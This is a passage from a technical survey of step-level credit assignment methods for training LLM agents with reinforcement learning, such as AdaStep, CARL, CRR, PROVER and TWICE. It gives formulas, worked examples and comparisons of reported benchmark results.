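A state that occurs only once is alone in its group, so its return equals the group's mean, its step-level advantage is zero, and only GRPO's credit remains. On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups had a single member. Early in training, over 20% had ten or more members, even though there were only eight runs, because the agents kept returning to the same states. By update 140, most groups had six to eight members, which suggests that the runs were following much the same path.

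Coding agents rarely see exactly the same thing twice because their files and command outputs change as they work. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to work using shell commands, with groups of four runs and at most six steps per run. GiGPO scored below GSPO, a relative of GRPO without step-level credit, in seven of nine comparisons. GSPO also differs from GRPO in how it limits each update, so step-level credit may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect this result if GiGPO found few useful step-level groups.

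Su and Wen's own method compares commands instead of states. It represents each shell command by its syntax tree and defines the distance between two commands as the number of edits needed to turn one representation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The method groups runs with similar command histories and gives credit to a kind of command if the runs that used it did better than the group's average. The full method, which also includes a whole-run advantage and another comparison of similar commands, beat both GiGPO and GSPO in eight of the nine comparisons. However, the distance is designed to give little weight to file paths, so in the coding run from earlier, opening the right file and opening the wrong one would probably count as the same action.

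Matching states too loosely causes a similar problem. GiGPO matches states only by what the environment currently shows, so two agents on the same search page count as being in the same state even if one has ten steps left and the other has two. The second agent is more likely to fail whatever it clicks, but GiGPO attributes the failure to that click. HGPO, a later method, also compares the recent history, which makes the comparisons fairer but leaves fewer runs in each group.

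### Discounting unreliable comparisons

Even when two runs are in the same state, their returns also depend on what happens afterwards. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop, where the task is to buy a three-pack of meat snacks in a certain flavour. Two runs choose the right flavour on the same page and both succeed, but one finishes in 8 steps while the other visits more pages and takes 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of +3.33 in the 8-step run and −1.51 in the 23-step run.

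AdaStep, published in October 2026, multiplies the step-level advantage by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that depends on the state:

*w*(*s*) = Var[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] / ( Var[*Q*(*s*, *a*)] + average of Var[*R* | *s*, *a*] )

The first variance measures how much the expected return differs across the actions the policy takes in this state. The second measures how much the return still varies after the same action, because of later choices and luck. The coefficient is therefore the share of the variation in return that the choice of action explains.

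The formula comes from asking which multiple of the estimated advantage *Â* lies closest, on average, to the true advantage *A*. Minimising the mean squared error gives

*w* = E[*Â* · *A*] / E[*Â*²]

With *N* independent returns in the group, the numerator equals Var[*Q*] · (*N* − 1)/*N* and the denominator equals Var[*R*] · (*N* − 1)/*N*. The factor (*N* − 1)/*N* cancels, and Var[*R*] splits into the two terms in the formula.

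The coefficient can be small even when one action is much better than another. In the earlier example, the agent chooses one action 75% of the time, with a 60% success rate, and the other 25% of the time, with a 20% success rate. The variance between the actions is 0.75 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.30² = 0.03. The total variance of the result is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so the coefficient is 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12. The better action triples the chance of success, but 88% of the variation in results still comes from what happens later.

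In practice, AdaStep has to estimate the coefficient from the few returns in a group:

*ŵ* = 1 − (average variance within each action) / (variance of all returns in the group)

It makes this estimate only if the group contains at least two different actions, each tried at least twice, which is still very little data. If two equally good actions were each tried twice, *ŵ* would still average one third whenever the returns differed. The theory also assumes independent returns, but GiGPO's groups can include several visits from the same run, and these all share that run's final reward.

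AdaStep keeps full step-level credit (*w* = 1) in groups with too little data for an estimate. When Wang, Wu and colleagues set *w* to 0 in those groups instead, success with a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 97.6% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 82.4% to 80.1% on WebShop, which suggests that noisy step-level credit was better than none.

For the two clicks on the right flavour, AdaStep changed the advantages to +1.07 and +0.35. AdaStep's average success rate was higher than GiGPO's with all three models and on all three benchmarks, by 0.5 to 9.4 points. On ALFWorld, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a success rate of 71.1% with either GRPO or GiGPO and 73.7% with AdaStep.

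### Runs that share a beginning

A training method can make states recur rather than rely on them recurring by chance. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Tree-GRPO, which starts with *M* ordinary runs for each task. It then picks *N* random steps in each run, starts a new branch from each step, and can repeat this *L* times. Each initial run becomes a tree, and the task ends up with *M* · (*L* · *N* + 1) complete runs.

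Branches use less computing time than full runs because they reuse the beginning. If a full run uses a budget *B* and the branches start halfway through on average, the expected total is

*M* · *B* + *M* · *L* · *N* · *B* / 2

The printed formula omits the second *M*, but the paper's count of runs implies it. With two trees, two branches per tree and one round, the formula with it included gives six complete runs for the budget of four, which matches the paper's estimate of about 1.5 times as many samples.

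Tree-GRPO compares each run's reward with those of the other runs in its tree and with those of all runs of the task, standardises both differences as GRPO does, and adds the results. If a tree's three runs earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, their advantages within the tree are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. Steps shared by all three runs receive all three advantages, which sum to zero (ignoring adjustments for run length). After a branching point the advantages don't cancel, so the steps there receive the credit for the difference in reward. The comparison with all runs of the task credits the shared beginning.

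A branch can still be long, and all its steps receive the same credit. If the coding agent branches just before opening the wrong file, every later step in the branch receives the same penalty as that mistake, even if the step was sensible. With random branching points, this averages out only over many trees.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on eleven question-answering datasets, with search as the only tool. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it outperformed training on independent runs while using a quarter of the budget. Search suits the method because the text of a run contains nearly everything a new branch needs. Branching a coding agent's run would again involve all the difficulties of replay.

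### Uncertainty as a sign of importance

Random branching often selects steps where nothing much depends on the action. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, define the criticality of a state as the amount by which the result varies when the agent chooses again there:

*C*(*s*) = standard deviation of *R* over actions *a*′ drawn from the policy in state *s*

After *a*′, the agent always picks its most probable next token, so the variation comes mainly from the choice of *a*′. The researchers measured this variation in 294 states from 70 search tasks. In more than half, choosing again had almost no effect on the result. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward exceeded 0.4. The maximum possible for a reward between 0 and 1 is 0.5.

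Measuring criticality in this way takes too many continuations for training, so CARL uses the agent's uncertainty instead. It samples *N* possible responses *Y* and averages how improbable they were per token:

*H*(*s*) = −(1/*N*) · Σ (1/|*Y*|) · log π(*Y* | *s*)

This quantity, the action entropy, was higher in critical states than in uncritical ones (p = 0.002). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy is a useful guide to critical states, but using it to pick them often gives the wrong state.

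CARL uses entropy only to decide where to branch, repeatedly choosing the state with the fewest branches relative to its entropy. It computes an action's credit from final rewards, as the average result after the action minus the average result from the state before it. CARL therefore wastes branches on uncertain choices that don't affect the outcome, but those choices receive no credit on average.

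CARL leaves states with only one sampled action out of the update. With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 actions per run, it updated the policy on 32 actions per task, 72% fewer than GRPO's 115. But the agent had to take more actions to collect the data, 141 per task. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 57.4 to 59.2 across seven question-answering datasets.

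With up to ten actions per run, CARL scored 58.4 and GRPO 57.0. When CARL branched at random states instead of uncertain ones, it scored 56.2, although the agent took slightly more actions. So in this test, the gain came from choosing uncertain states rather than from branching alone. The differences are small, and the paper's results table doesn't show the spread between training runs.

GACA uses uncertainty to decide how much to trust step-level credit. The method comes from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It needs no additional samples, because it looks only at the response that the agent actually gave. The surprise of step *t* is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, and its score is this surprise divided by the run's average:

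*H*ₜ = −(1/|*a*ₜ|) · Σⱼ log π(token *j* of *a*ₜ | everything before it)

*c*ₜ = *H*ₜ / average of *H* over the run

With the default settings, the score determines a weight λ, which mixes GRPO's advantage with GiGPO's step-level one:

λₜ = min(0.5 + 0.25 · *c*ₜ, 1)

total advantage = (1 − λₜ) · GRPO advantage + λₜ · step-level advantage

A step of average surprise therefore gets 75% of its credit from the local comparison, and a step with at least twice the average surprise gets all of its credit from that comparison.

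On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% success, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed weight. Shuffling the scores among the steps of each run lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which step received which weight. Each figure averages three evaluations of one trained model, not three training runs.

The agent's choices vary more in states with higher scores. Two fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time in those states, compared with 10.4% in states with lower scores. This diagnostic did not test whether the different actions changed the result.

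The entropy of an agent's choice can be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. If an agent chooses between two ways of listing a folder with probability 0.50 each, the entropy is log 2, or 0.69, even though either would do. At step 7 of the coding run, the agent almost always skips the full test suite. If it does so 97% of the time, the entropy is only 0.13, although running the suite would raise the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.35. CARL would rarely branch there, and even its exact measure of criticality would be low, because the agent so rarely runs the suite.

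Averaging surprise over tokens adds another distortion. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, and one of them decides which of two files to open. If that token has a surprise of 0.69 and the others 0.02 each, the average is 0.023, hardly more than the 0.020 of a response with no decision. A loosely worded thought can easily score higher.

### Gain in the probability of the right answer

When the task has a known answer, the policy's probabilities can also measure whether a step brought the agent closer to it. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), a method called IGPO gives each step a reward equal to its information gain:

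*ig*ₜ = *P*ₜ(correct answer) − *P*ₜ₋₁(correct answer)

*P*ₜ is the probability that the policy would assign to the correct answer if it had to answer after step *t*, adjusted for the answer's length. The last step receives the final reward instead of a gain in *P*ₜ. The calculation takes one extra pass through the model per step and no new actions in the environment. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a similar gain to decide which search states get more branches.

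If a search raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, its reward is 0.35. Unlike potential-based shaping, IGPO doesn't subtract the remaining potential at the end, so a run can keep these rewards even if its final answer is wrong.

*CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several steps, measured the total gain, which can exceed 1, in 3,972 runs. The average was 4.06 in runs with correct answers and 2.10 in runs whose answers were completely wrong, so failed runs also had substantial gain. The difference may partly reflect easier questions, according to the paper.

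The gain can also miss a necessary step. In an example from *CARL*, the question is where Ruth Scurr's husband graduated. The agent first learns that he is the political theorist John Dunn, from a page with no information about his education. This may barely change the probability of the correct answer, "King's College, Cambridge", yet the agent needs the name for its next search. A page that lists the right answer among many others can also produce a gain, even if the agent has no reason to choose that answer. Most coding tasks have no single correct text whose probability could be measured.

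### Actions that look likely in hindsight

Another approach asks how probable an action becomes once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call their method HCAPO and define the hindsight ratio as

ρ = *h*(*a* | *s*, final state) / π(*a* | *s*)

where *h* is the probability of the action given both the situation and the successful final state. HCAPO multiplies the discounted return by ρ to estimate the value of the step.

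In theory, this ratio provides the information needed to assign credit. If all we know about the ending is that the run succeeded, Bayes' rule gives ρ = *Q*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*). In the example with two actions, the ratios are 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying *V* by ρ − 1 gives the true advantages, +0.10 and −0.30.

HCAPO has to estimate *h*, so it adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures how probable the action's tokens are. It does not divide this figure by the action's ordinary probability. It divides by the average hindsight probability of all steps in the run and limits the result to a fixed range:

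ρₜ ≈ hindsight probability of *a*ₜ / average hindsight probability over the run

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose one action has a probability of 0.20 beforehand and 0.60 in hindsight, and a routine action has 0.90 both times. The true ratios of hindsight to prior probability are 3 and 1. If these are the only two steps, the average hindsight probability is 0.75, so HCAPO estimates the ratios as 0.8 and 1.2. The routine action gets more credit, even though knowing the outcome doesn't change its probability.

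The ratio also can't distinguish between the steps of a failed run, because the return it multiplies is zero. In successful runs, HCAPO sets negative hindsight credit to zero, so its main effect is to reinforce some steps of those runs more than others. Tan and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop. Spreading the credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld figure to 96.9%, which may mean that the unsmoothed scores often pointed to a step near the important one.

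### Implicit rewards

A second model can supply a reward for each step even if it has learned only from the results of whole runs. An implicit reward generally has the form

β · log( π_φ(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*) )

Here π_φ is the model trained to prefer better runs, and π_ref is a model used for comparison. If π_φ gives an action a probability of 0.30 and π_ref gives it 0.20, the reward is β · log 1.5, or about 0.41β. The DPO loss contains the same ratio, and the critic in SWEET-RL scores steps similarly.

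*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) applies the idea in a method called iStar. It alternates between training the implicit process reward model and training the agent, so the step rewards can adjust as the agent's behaviour changes. Each step's credit combines an advantage computed from these rewards with the advantage of the whole run.

The reward measures what distinguishes the preferred runs, which may not be what made them succeed. If preferred runs usually begin with a written plan, planning will earn a positive reward even where it makes no difference.

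### Citations checked against other runs

Self-Credit asks the agent which steps mattered and uses sibling runs to check its answers. When the history grows too long, the agent writes a summary and cites the earlier steps that contained important evidence. Yin and colleagues then match similar steps across runs, for example searches that returned largely the same documents. Each cited step's advantage is the run's GRPO advantage multiplied by a weight:

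| Run | Runs that cite a matching step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | At least two successful runs, no failed run | *w*ₛ, larger than β |
| Successful | At least one failed run | 1 |
| Successful | Any other case | β |
| Failed | At least two failed runs, no successful run | *w*_f, at least 1 |
| Failed | Any other case | 1 |

Steps that the agent doesn't cite keep a weight of 1. Because steps cited in both successes and failures lose their bonus, the comparison limits how much extra credit the agent can collect by citing everything.

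The weights measure which steps the agent considered useful and whether that judgment correlated with success. They can miss a decisive mistake that the agent never cites, such as a skipped check, which leaves no step to cite. The method also assumes that steps contribute independently, so it can misjudge two searches that are useful only together.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, Self-Credit beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. The gains were 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of research tasks on the open web.

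### Why the gains cannot be ranked

Four of these methods have results on both ALFWorld and WebShop that seem easy to compare:

| Method | Model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% | 86.1% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| GACA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% | 96.9% | 56.8% | 81.0% |
| GiGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 90.2% | 66.1% | 75.2% |
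| HCAPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| AdaStep | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 97.7% | 66.1% | 82.4% |
| GACA | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 98.2% | 66.1% | 83.6% |
| AdaStep | Qwen3-4B | 77.6% | 93.0% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| AdaStep | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1% | 73.7% | 38.8% | 65.2% |

The GRPO columns contain repeated numbers because much of the literature reuses one set of baselines from Feng and colleagues. The GACA paper states that it quotes them, and the GRPO figures in the HCAPO paper are identical. AdaStep's WebShop baseline for the 7-billion-parameter model also matches theirs exactly, including the reported spread. Feng and colleagues allowed 15 steps per WebShop run and AdaStep allowed 30, so part of AdaStep's 16-point gain may come from the longer limit.

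Training time differs too. GACA's small model trained for 300 updates on ALFWorld and scored 92.2% at update 150. The reported 96.9% comes from the checkpoint that did best in evaluation. The same method can also give very different results in different papers. With the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, PPO reached 80.4% in Feng and colleagues' experiments and 43.2% in Wang, Wu and colleagues', a gap larger than any gain in the table.

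The search results are even less comparable, because they use different questions, search tools and measures of accuracy. Budgets also range from about four full runs per task for Tree-GRPO to 16 complete runs, many with shared beginnings, for CARL. Zhang deliberately does not compile a leaderboard from such papers. Comparisons within one training set-up, such as AdaStep against GiGPO or GACA against a version with shuffled scores, are more informative.

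Before training, developers can run the agent a few times on each of their own tasks and count how often it returns to an identical state, to check whether GiGPO or AdaStep would have anything to compare.

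## How are branches from tested steps used in training?

A branch from a restored step provides an alternative action and its result. Developers can train the agent to imitate an alternative that worked, or they can keep the original run and use the branch only to estimate how good the original action was. Branches take computing time that could have gone into ordinary training runs, so developers can test only a few steps and have to choose which ones.

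### Imitating an alternative that worked

Li, Zeng and colleagues, who defined a critical step as one where another action turns failure into success, train on such steps with a method called Critical Step Optimization (CSO). It starts from CK-Pro-8B, an agent with 8 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate successful runs. Each round of training has five stages:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks, and CSO keeps only the failed runs.
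2. At each step of a failed run, a stronger model (the expert) proposes five alternative actions.
3. A scorer rates the agent's action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. Each alternative that scored above 0.65 replaces the original action, and the agent itself continues from there to the end.
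5. If the new run succeeds, the alternative and the original action form a DPO pair.

The scorer is a prompted judge, though the paper calls it a process reward model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is both the expert and the judge.

Both actions in a pair follow the same history, and each is a single response. This avoids DPO's difficulty with whole runs, where one label covers many steps. The agent itself continues from the alternative action, so a successful branch also shows that the agent can use that action.

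An expert can also correct habits that are hard to detect from the agent's own samples. At step 7 of the failed coding run, for example, the agent almost always skips the full test suite. If all five of the expert's alternatives run the suite, and the agent then succeeds 35% of the time from each, the probability that at least one branch succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. CSO is less likely to identify the wrong file choice at step 3, because the judge may score that choice 0.45 or higher.

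Li, Zeng and colleagues tested CSO on GAIA-Text-103, the 103 text-only questions from GAIA, and on 100 questions from XBench-DeepSearch:

| Further training | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 23% |
| Imitation of the agent's own successful runs | 34.9% | 20% |
| DPO, expert's successful runs against the agent's failed ones | 38.9% | 22% |
| DPO on single steps, using only the judge's scores | 38.9% | 25% |
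| IPR, DPO on steps from successful and failed runs | 44.6% | 24% |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29% |

These test sets are small. On GAIA, 49.5% corresponds to 51 correct answers, compared with 46 for IPR and 37 for the starting agent. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 7 percentage points. The gain over the starting agent is then about two standard errors, but the lead over IPR is less than one. Using three runs reduces random variation in the agent's answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

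Removing parts of the method shows what the judge and the branches contribute:

| Selection of pairs | GAIA-Text-103 | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and successful branch | 49.5% | 671 |
| Successful branch only | 48.5% | 1,967 |
| Judge only | 43.6% | 4,126 |

Leaving out the judge lowered the score by one question, and leaving out the branches lowered it by six. The judge therefore mainly saves work, while testing the alternatives seems to improve the training data. The paper says CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps. This matches 671 / 4,126, so it appears to be a share of the pairs the judge selected rather than of all steps in the runs.

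CSO has no placebo branches, so some of its 671 pairs may come from luck. That share could be large, since CSO's pass rate was about 16%, while unchanged actions in *ReplayRCA* led to success in 27.7% of continuations, though on different tasks.

### How much the expert contributes

About half of the GAIA gain depended on the expert's actions. When the pairs instead contrasted the agent's own successful and failed actions at the same critical steps, the agent answered 44 questions correctly (42.7%), 7 more than the starting agent. With full CSO, it answered 14 more. The expert also contributed to the 7-question gain, because CSO had chosen the critical steps by comparing the agent's actions with the expert's.

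Access to a stronger model doesn't explain the whole result, because DPO on the expert's complete successful runs reached only 38.9%. Other experts also helped on the 39 easiest GAIA questions. The starting agent answered 18 of these correctly, and CSO raised this to 21 with GPT-4.1, 22 with the open model Qwen3-235B and 24 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These differences are too small to rank the experts.

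Building the pairs took about 168 million tokens, 19% more than the 141 million for DPO with the judge's scores alone. Neither figure includes the agent's original runs, which took another 170 million tokens (123,000 tasks at an average of 1,381 tokens per run). Including them reduces the difference to about 9%. Testing branches would take more tokens on long coding tasks, where each continuation is longer.

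### Scoring the original action against a branch

An agent can also learn from branches without a stronger model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, train a coding agent with a method called CRR. The agent makes eight runs of each task, and CRR tests up to four steps in each run. It restores the state before the step, draws a different action from the agent's own policy and lets the agent continue once. The credit for the original action is

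credit = *R*(run) − *R*(branch)

The original run stays in the training data, and its untested steps keep the GRPO advantage, without the division by the standard deviation.

CRR prefers steps where the agent is uncertain and the action is likely to change something:

score = *H*ₜ · (1 + 0.6 · type)

*H*ₜ is the average entropy of the tokens in the tool call. The type value is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit. CRR tests the highest-scoring steps among those with entropy above 0.4, but never the final submission.

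Suppose CRR tests steps 3 and 6 of the failed coding run, which belongs to a group with three successes in eight. The branch from step 3 opens the right file and succeeds, while the branch from step 6 fails:

| Step | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, opened the wrong file | 0 − 1 | −1 |
| 6, accepted a narrow test | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| All others | 0 − 0.375 | −0.375 |

Step 6 did the most damage in this run, but it now gets a smaller penalty than the step where the agent read the issue. Measuring a step's credit from one branch is very noisy, and a different continuation could have given step 6 a credit of −1.

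Over many repetitions, with new continuations of both the original action and the alternatives, the average credit at a fixed step is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q* of the alternatives

If the agent opens each file half the time, the average credit for opening the wrong one is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, twice its ordinary advantage of −0.10. If the agent takes an action with probability *p* and CRR draws alternatives in proportion to the policy, the two quantities are related by

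CRR's average credit = advantage / (1 − *p*)

CRR's credit has the same sign as the advantage, but it gives extra weight to actions that the agent takes often. In the earlier example with success rates of 60% and 20%, the advantages were +0.10 and −0.30, while CRR's average credits are +0.40 and −0.40. The entropy threshold excludes choices that are almost certain, where this extra weight would become very large. It would probably also exclude step 7, so CRR would miss the habit that CSO's expert could correct. CRR also chooses steps based on the whole run, so the complete update is a biased estimate of the usual policy gradient.

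When all eight original runs in a group fail, GRPO has no signal, but branches can still provide one because a successful branch gives the tested step a credit of −1. If each of 32 branches had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 81% of such groups.

### CRR's results and the cost of restoring states

Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 coding tasks. They kept only tasks whose reference solution gave the same test results three times, and used fixed software packages and recorded web replies to make replay more reliable.

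After 40.1 hours of training on the same eight GPUs, including time spent on branches, the agent trained with CRR solved 41.7% of SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for GRPO. By then, GRPO had completed 37,824 ordinary runs and CRR had completed 24,000. The results are averages over three training seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 0.8 points in the main comparison, so the 5-point gain is unlikely to be noise from training. CRR also scored 4.8 and 4.7 points higher on two other coding benchmarks, but it used more computing time than GRPO in those comparisons.

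The same branches were less useful when GRPO trained on them directly. In another experiment, a branch replaced the original run whenever its result was better, which happened 12% of the time, and GRPO trained on the resulting groups. With 48 processor-hours per training run, this method reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary GRPO and 36.2% for CRR. A successful branch still contains many irrelevant steps, and GRPO gives them all the same credit, which may partly explain why the method scored below CRR.

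CRR's advantage depends on how cheaply the environment can return to an earlier state. Li, Wang and colleagues multiplied the cost of saving, restoring and replaying states while keeping the total budget at 48 processor-hours:

| Cost of replay | CRR | GRPO | Original runs CRR completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 36.2% | 33.4% | about 6,000 |
| Doubled | 34.8% | 33.4% | about 4,312 |
| Quadrupled | 33.2% | 33.4% | about 2,760 |

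The gain disappears between two and four times the actual cost. This test used one training seed, so it gives only a rough limit. Tasks that need large databases or slow virtual machines could easily exceed it.

CRR seems to have improved the agent's edits more than its search for the right place to edit. An automatic classifier labeled 14% of all tasks as incomplete fixes, compared with 25% for GRPO, and 7% as fixes that broke something else, compared with 12%. Edits in the wrong place stayed at about 22% to 23%. This fits CRR's tendency to test edits rather than file reads, but the evidence is weak because the classifier left 11% of CRR's tasks unexplained, compared with none of GRPO's.

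### Measuring a segment that a judge proposes

CRR tests several steps with one branch each. PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead uses 16 continuations on one short segment.

The method uses only groups of eight runs in which one, two or three succeeded. It takes the shortest successful run from each group and gives it to a judge, GPT-5.4-mini, together with previews of the failed runs. The judge, which can search the failed runs and read parts of them, looks for a difficulty that several of them share. It then picks up to four consecutive steps in the successful run that solved or avoided that difficulty.

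PROVER next restores the states just before and just after this segment and runs the agent eight times from each. The estimated advantage of the segment is

*Â* = success rate after the segment − success rate before it

If the estimate is positive, PROVER adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise, the run keeps its ordinary credit.

In the coding group with three successes, each successful run has a GRPO advantage of +0.625. Suppose the judge picks the step where one of these runs opened the right file. If 3 of 8 continuations started just before that step succeed, and 5 of 8 started just after it succeed, the step's estimated effect is 5/8 − 3/8 = 0.25. The step then receives 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875, while the run's other steps keep 0.625. All steps in the failed runs still share the same penalty, because PROVER singles out only helpful segments.

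Keeping only positive estimates introduces a bias, which the paper acknowledges. If a segment makes no difference and the chance of success is 0.40 on both sides of it, its estimate will still be positive about 40% of the time by luck, and the average bonus will be about 0.10. PROVER can therefore reward an irrelevant segment that the judge picked, though less than one that raises the chance of success.

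These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| SPO-chain, continuations at fixed points | 94.3% | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| CriticSearch, scores from a judge | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| PROVER | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

PROVER's average was 4.3 points higher than GRPO's with this model and 5.4 points higher with a 2-billion-parameter model. Adding more ordinary runs did not help on average, and segments picked by a judge led to better agents than segments picked at random. GPT-5.4 did worse as the judge than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in all three environments. However, the reported spread comes from repeated evaluations of each trained agent, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

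PROVER generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, depending on the environment. The increase is small because many groups don't qualify, and PROVER tests only one segment in each of the others. The judge cost about 4 to 11 US dollars per 100 updates.

### Holding luck fixed across branches

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces noise by using the same random numbers in the original run and its branch, instead of averaging more continuations. The "luck" in the title is the randomness in the agent's later choices, since the search tool always gives the same reply to the same query.

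Their method, TWICE, uses the fact that a model can sample each token by adding random noise to the score of every possible token and choosing the highest total:

next token = the *v* with the largest [ score(*v*) / temperature + noise(*v*) ]

With Gumbel noise, each token is chosen with its usual probability, and fixing the noise determines which token is chosen.

TWICE labels the noise by run, step, line and position in the line. A branch gets new noise for the alternative action, then reuses the original run's noise from the next step onward. The noise for later steps still matches even if the alternative is longer or shorter than the original action. If the two texts diverge within a line, they can use the same noise again from the next line. This partly solves the alignment problem with Shah's suggestion of shared random numbers.

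Suppose the agent succeeds 55% of the time after its original action and 45% of the time after an alternative. These are the chances of each result from one pair of runs:

| Difference in reward | Separate luck | Ideal shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| +1, original does better | 30% | 10% |
| 0, same result | 50% | 90% |
| −1, alternative does better | 20% | 0% |

The average difference is 0.10 in both cases, but separate luck often makes the worse action look better. Finding the right sign with 95% reliability takes about 130 pairs with separate luck and 29 with ideal shared luck. In general, the variance becomes

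variance with shared luck = (1 − ρ) · variance with separate luck

where ρ measures how strongly the two results move together. Surio and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.57, so sharing the noise removed 57% of the variance.

TWICE draws the alternative from the agent's ordinary policy without excluding the original action, so the average difference is the ordinary advantage rather than CRR's contrast. If the agent writes the same action again, the credit is zero and no continuation is needed.

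TWICE is more likely to test a step when the predicted chance of different results is higher and when the continuation takes less compute. It divides the measured difference by the probability of testing the step, which keeps the estimate unbiased. For example, if a step had a 0.25 chance of being tested and the difference is +1, the credit is +4, to make up for the three times in four when TWICE wouldn't have tested it. In the update, TWICE scales this credit and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

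Surio and colleagues trained search agents that could make at most four searches per question. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven datasets, and the number of tokens generated per update compared with GRPO:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0× |
| GRPO with twice as many runs | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0× |
| CRR | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7× |
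| VinePPO, continuations from every step | 40.8% | 44.8% | 3.2× |
| AT²PO, tree search | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0× |
| TWICE | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7× |

When TWICE's branches had separate luck instead of shared luck, the 3B model's result fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. Shared luck therefore accounts for 1.5 points of the 5.3-point gain over GRPO, and the other 3.8 points come from using branches and choosing where to place them.

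Surio and colleagues also compared the credit for 1,036 decisions with advantages measured from 128 continuations each. Among decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction, TWICE gave 6.9% the wrong sign, compared with 21.7% for CRR and 31.8% for GRPO. This measure favours TWICE because its pairs often tie, and a credit of zero doesn't count as wrong. In the pairs used for training, 71% of TWICE's results were ties and 7% had the wrong sign, compared with 48% and 22% for CRR. Excluding ties, TWICE was still wrong less often, in about 24% of pairs compared with 42% for CRR.

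Shared luck helps most when the choice of action hardly matters. The correlation ρ was 0.72 for decisions with an advantage close to zero and 0.21 for those with an advantage above 0.4 in absolute value. TWICE therefore reduces false credit for unimportant steps more than it improves the measurement of important ones.

Long runs are harder to keep aligned. If the probabilities for the next token differ by at most ε while two continuations agree, the chance that they stay identical for *L* tokens is at least

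((1 − ε) / (1 + ε))ᴸ

With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 67% for 200 tokens but only 0.2% for 3,200, the approximate length of a full run in the CRR experiments. Different texts can still lead to the same result, so shared luck may also help in longer runs, but the experiments covered at most eight searches per run.

### Credit in teams of agents

In a team of LLM agents, one agent might write a plan and another carry it out, so a training method has to divide the final reward between agents as well as between steps. Some methods give every message in a run the same score. Others remove an agent and measure what changes, or use Shapley values to divide the reward.

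Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, replace one message at a time. Their method, C3, restores the text before a message, draws several alternatives from the agent that wrote it and lets the rest of the team finish. The credit for an alternative is

credit = its average reward − average reward of the other alternatives

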